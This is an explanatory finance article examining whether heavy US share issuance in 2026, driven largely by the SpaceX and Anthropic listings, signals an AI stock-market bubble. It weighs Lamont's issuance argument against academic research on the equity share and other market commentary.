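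Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 1* (November 2025) illustrates the motive with a company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares. If enthusiasts bid the shares up to $2, the company can sell them 100 new shares and buy 200 more carrots. It then has 300 carrots and 200 shares, so each share is worth $1.50. The old shareholders have gained 50 cents a share and the new ones have lost 50 cents.

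Lamont watches what companies do because their executives' opinions are a poor guide. In 2000, near the peak of the dot-com bubble, more than 80% of chief financial officers said their shares were undervalued. Steve Ballmer, then president of Microsoft, was an exception, saying in September 1999 that "there's such an overvaluation of tech stocks it's absurd". In December 1999, all five of the largest US companies were increasing their share counts.

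### From "not yet" to 70%

In December 2025 O'Mahony used Lamont's argument to calm fears of a bubble in an Irish Times article, *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble*. O'Mahony reported that only one of the five largest US companies was issuing shares, while the others were buying them back. The article also quoted Lamont's view that net issuance is "arguably the single best predictor of long-term stock returns". But Lamont made that claim about the shares of individual companies, and there is less evidence for the market as a whole.

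In January 2026 Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, judged the market by four signs, which he calls the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse:

| Sign | Question | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Are prices unreasonably high by past standards and in experts' opinion? | Plausibly | Yes, with a stronger case |
| Bubble beliefs | Do unusually many investors think prices are too high but will keep rising? | Yes | Yes |
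| Issuance | Are companies selling unusually large amounts of stock and buying back little? | No | Yes |
| Inflows | Are unusually many new investors entering the market? | Yes | Yes |

He gave issuance and overvaluation the most weight because they are easier to measure and compare across time. Companies were still buying back more stock than they sold, so he concluded that there was no bubble. He was already hedging in an interview that Fortune (2026) published on 1 February: "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet."

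By 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, Lamont had changed his mind. He put the chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble at 70%, according to Lichtenberg's *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (2026). His main reason was share issuance. US companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the 12 months to 12 November, or 3.1% of the market's value, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. The year before, they had bought back a net $69 billion.

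Lamont also thought the case for overvaluation had become stronger, because long-term interest rates after inflation had risen by about one percentage point. Still, he called the market "not absurdly overvalued". That does not fit easily with his January definition of a bubble, which requires "an obviously overvalued asset".

### How much of the $2.4 trillion was SpaceX?

Lichtenberg points out that SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the total because Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value. SpaceX raised only about $86 billion, and its earlier owners kept 95% of the stock. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market.

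Apart from SpaceX, the net selling behind the November 2026 signal came from the Magnificent Seven, a group of very large US technology companies. In the year to November 2024, they bought back $144 billion more stock than they sold. Two years later, they sold $276 billion more than they bought back. Net sales by all companies except SpaceX were $192 billion, so the rest of the market must have bought back about $84 billion more than it issued.

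Lamont called the SpaceX question "tough". He did not think one company could make a wave of issuance, but he suggested that when a handful of companies dominate the market, waves may be concentrated too.

His counting method probably also explains why his articles disagree. In January he estimated that companies were buying back around $500 billion a year more stock than they sold, but his November series gives $69 billion for about the same period. The January article also has issuance peaking at just over 2% of the market in 2021, while Acadian Asset Management puts that peak above 3.1%. Leaving newly listed companies out of the January series would explain both differences. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont values the companies that listed in 2025 at about $400 billion, which is close to the gap between the two buyback figures.

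Other data suggest that companies did shift from buying back shares to issuing them, though by less than $2.4 trillion. Federal Reserve figures cited by The News International show net issuance of $205.1 billion, probably as an annual rate, in the first quarter of 2026, before SpaceX listed.

### What followed earlier surges?

The best-known test for the whole market dates from 2000, when Baker and Wurgler, in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, compared how US companies raised money in one year with how the stock market did in the next. Using annual totals from 1927 to 1996, they calculated the equity share:

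S = e / (e + d)

Here e is the value of new shares and d is the value of new long-term debt. If companies sell $20 billion of shares and $80 billion of bonds, S is 20%, close to the average of 21%. Baker and Wurgler preferred this ratio to the amount of stock sold because companies can finance an investment with either shares or debt. The companies' choice between the two is better evidence of what managers think of the share price than the total they raise.

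| Equity share | Market return in the next year | Same, with all companies weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of years (below 14%) | 14% | 27% |
| Highest quarter of years (above 27%) | −6% | −8% |

This pattern could arise without managers exploiting investors' mistakes. In Pástor and Veronesi's model of IPO waves, companies go public when investors are content with lower returns, so low returns would be expected afterwards. Baker and Wurgler tested a similar explanation. If investors' willingness to accept lower returns explained the pattern, low returns should also follow years of heavy corporate investment, but they found almost no such relationship. The equity share also sometimes predicted a loss for the whole market, and rational investors would be unlikely to buy shares expecting to lose money. Baker and Wurgler concluded that managers were taking advantage of inflated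 prices.

Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005) argued in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* that the pattern was an artefact. They built on Paul Schultz's 2003 paper on "pseudo market timing", in which companies sell more stock after prices rise without knowing where prices will go next.

Share sales can seem to predict returns even when returns are random. If the first of two years is good, companies sell more stock after it than before, and the second year will probably be less good. If the first year is bad, companies sell less stock after it than before, and the second year will probably be better. In both cases, the higher issuance tends to come before the lower return, even though nobody predicted the returns.

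This bias shrinks as the data cover more years. It is roughly

−k(1 + 3d) / T

where k measures how closely returns and unexpected changes in issuance move together, d measures how much issuance in one year resembles issuance in the last (and is no longer the value of debt), and T is the number of years. If d is 0.5, (1 + 3d) / T is 0.25 for ten years of data but only 0.03 for 75.

Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006), in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, measured the bias with 50,000 simulations of a market in which companies reacted to returns but could not predict them. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a pattern as strong as the real one, and the bias accounted for less than 2% of the measured effect. Even if issuance were perfectly correlated with returns, about 88% of the effect would remain. They also argued that Butler and colleagues had weakened the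 pattern by removing only the crash years that followed a high equity share.

The reply answers this objection convincingly, though two of its three authors were defending their own earlier result. It does not cover Schultz's original argument, which was about the returns of newly listed companies and involves a different bias. The equity share is also a weak predictor of returns in any single year. It explained less than a quarter of the variation in returns, and the test used only about 75 yearly observations.

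Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, is skeptical about using such signals to trade. He said in Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026) that high issuance predicts low market returns, but like most indicators "it works about 52% of the time". He probably did not mean the figure as an exact estimate.

Lamont warned in the same podcast that issuance can signal a fall too early. In *Waiting for the IPO wave* he cites the internet company Netscape, whose IPO in August 1995 came more than four years before the market peaked. An investor who sold everything that month would have missed most of the boom.

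### The case that strong markets cause share sales

The day after SpaceX's debut, *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) reported two opposite interpretations of the surge. Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics noted that share sales had also surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market had followed each time. He thought the AI boom might be "approaching its final innings", although valuations were less extreme than at earlier peaks and strong earnings had supported the rise in prices.

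Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank argued that share sales usually result from strong markets and growing profits, so a surge is a sign of health. He found that over the previous three decades, the median return on US shares was about 8% within three months of an issuance wave and more than 20% within 12 months. The main exception was the financial crisis, when companies sold stock because they urgently needed money.

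BCA Research found a less favorable pattern in about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years, according to 董. The S&P 500's median gain in the 12 months after large IPOs was 8%, lower than at other times, and the index fell in about a fifth of cases. Much of the difference may come from when each firm starts measuring. An issuance wave can begin long before its largest IPO, so Deutsche Bank's figures may include more of the boom.

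A median also doesn't show the worst outcomes. If four of six waves are followed by good years and two by crashes, the median is still good. Goltermann's three examples show only bad outcomes, because he chose surges that came before bear markets and did not report how many other surges were harmless.

Reid and Lamont agree more than they seem to. Baker and Wurgler also found that the equity share rises after a year of high returns, as Reid would expect. Companies sell shares when demand is strong, whether or not it is sensible, so the amount they sell is not enough to tell whether the demand is sensible.

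Reid's explanation was more convincing in June than in November. It relied on booming inflows and on investors who did not yet own many shares. By November fund managers were cutting their technology holdings. In a Bank of America survey, the net share of managers holding more technology stock than usual fell from 37% to 12% in one month, the biggest drop since 2006. Meta and Anthropic still sold large amounts of stock.

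### Was 2026 like 1999?

On 31 October, The Irish Times' *Is Anthropic’s $100bn IPO a warning sign for investors?* (2026) said comparisons with the dot-com mania of 1999, when there was a flood of new listings, were common. On 21 November, two days after Anthropic's debut, the newspaper's *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) warned that the surge in share sales could mean markets were overpriced. Less than a year earlier, the newspaper had reported Lamont's figures as evidence against a bubble.

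The comparison works for the value of the companies that listed, but not for their number:

| | 1990s boom | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US IPOs in the year | 677 in 1996 | 311 | 90 | 121 by 10 November |
| Value of newly listed companies, as a share of the market | 5% in 1999 | 3% | 1% | About 5% from SpaceX and Anthropic alone |

The figures up to 2025 come from Lamont, who took them from Ritter's data. The 2026 count is from Renaissance Capital, which may include slightly different companies. The 5% for 2026 is the combined value of SpaceX and Anthropic at their first closing prices, counting only Anthropic's existing shares, divided by the roughly $65 trillion that Lamont gives for the US market in late 2025.

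Ingram notes in *Have investors in AI companies lost their minds?* that Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion was more than the combined value at listing of every US venture-backed company that went public from 1995 to 2000. This comparison doesn't adjust for inflation or the stock market's growth since then, so the percentages in the table are more informative.

Lamont's theory can support either measure. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, written before SpaceX listed, he imagined SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic going public at $1 trillion each, or 300 companies listing at $10 billion each. He would have called either a wave, because both bring $3 trillion of stock to market. SpaceX and Anthropic together passed that total without OpenAI.

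Value is the right measure of how the new companies will affect an investor who owns the whole market, but the number of companies matters more for learning what managers think of share prices. Three hundred companies that choose to sell shares make 300 separate judgments, while SpaceX and Anthropic make only two, and each may have had its own reasons. Lamont made this point about the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose huge 2019 IPO gave investors little information about the market as a whole.

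Ritter's research is another reason not to treat very large listings as a strong warning of a falling market. He told the Goldman Sachs podcast that newly listed companies with annual revenue below $100 million have on average underperformed the market, decade after decade. Larger companies have roughly matched the market after their first day of trading. If large companies are no better than anyone else at listing when shares are overpriced, their decisions to list are a poor sign of overpricing. However, Anthropic is far larger than most of the companies in this average.

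The failed listings of fall 2026 make a repeat of 1999 seem unlikely. A wave of share sales needs owners who want to sell and investors who accept their prices. The owners of Nscale, SB Energy and Oura wanted to sell, but many investors thought the prices were too high. In 1999 such companies would probably have found buyers. The owners would not sell for less, which suggests they did not consider the lower prices generous.

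First-day gains were also modest. In a bubble, Lamont expects many new shares to double on their first day, but SpaceX rose 19% and Anthropic 17%, about the long-run average for US IPOs.

In January he had said that a full-blown AI bubble might also bring at least one new listing every business day, $1 trillion of stock sales by the Magnificent Seven, and a doubling of the Nasdaq-100 within a year. By November fewer than three companies a week were listing, the Magnificent Seven had issued about $250 billion of stock, and technology shares were falling.

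Lamont told Lichtenberg that a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller listings, about five a week, were among the things that would make him certain of a bubble. Anthropic's sale mostly met the first condition, but the second was still far from being met on 5 December.

### Raising money for data centers

Companies may also sell stock because they need the money. Lamont's November article offers both explanations, that shares are overpriced and that companies have to pay for AI data centers. Asked which he preferred, he answered, "I’m not sure. Could be both."

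The carrot company shows why the difference matters. Suppose its 100 shares trade at their fair price of $1, and it sells 100 new ones to build a data center that costs $100 but is worth only $75. The company then has $175 of assets and 200 shares, so each share is worth 87.5 cents. Old and new shareholders each lose 12.5 cents a share, and neither group gains at the other's expense. If the company had instead sold the new shares at $2 and spent the $200 on data centers worth $150, each share would be worth $1.25. The old shareholders would have gained 25 cents a share despite the bad investment, and the new ones would have lost 75 cents.

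Anthropic's sale looks more like fundraising, because the company kept nearly all the proceeds of its base offer. Oura's looks more like owners cashing out, since most of the money would have gone to existing shareholders. Who receives the proceeds is an imperfect guide to motive, though, because Anthropic's remaining owners can sell later as their lock-ups end.

Companies can have a good reason to raise money and still deliver poor returns. Lamont told the Goldman Sachs podcast that waves of investment and share sales in railroads, and later in the internet, generally disappointed shareholders, even though the technology was valuable. Some of the most successful internet companies, including Google and Netflix, listed only after the crash.

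Research is divided on whether heavy investment is itself a warning. Baker and Wurgler found that actual investment had almost no relationship with later returns. But a 2000 study by Lamont found that returns were lower when companies planned to invest more. Baker and colleagues included that result in their simulations and did not find enough bias to cast doubt on it.

Debt makes 2026 harder to judge. In July Lamont saw heavy borrowing combined with buybacks as a sign that shares were cheap compared with bonds. He said that if companies sold large amounts of both stock and bonds, he could no longer tell which was overpriced, and the companies as a whole might be overpriced. By November companies were selling large amounts of both. Borrowing had also become much more expensive for some of them, and a company facing bond yields of 15%, like CoreWeave's, might sell stock even if it thought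 its shares were cheap.

Baker and Wurgler's ratio may therefore be less alarming than Lamont's $2.4 trillion. Goldman Sachs expected companies to sell $675 billion of new stock in 2026. That would put the equity share above 27%, the level that came before the worst returns, only if companies issued less than about $1.8 trillion of long-term debt that year.
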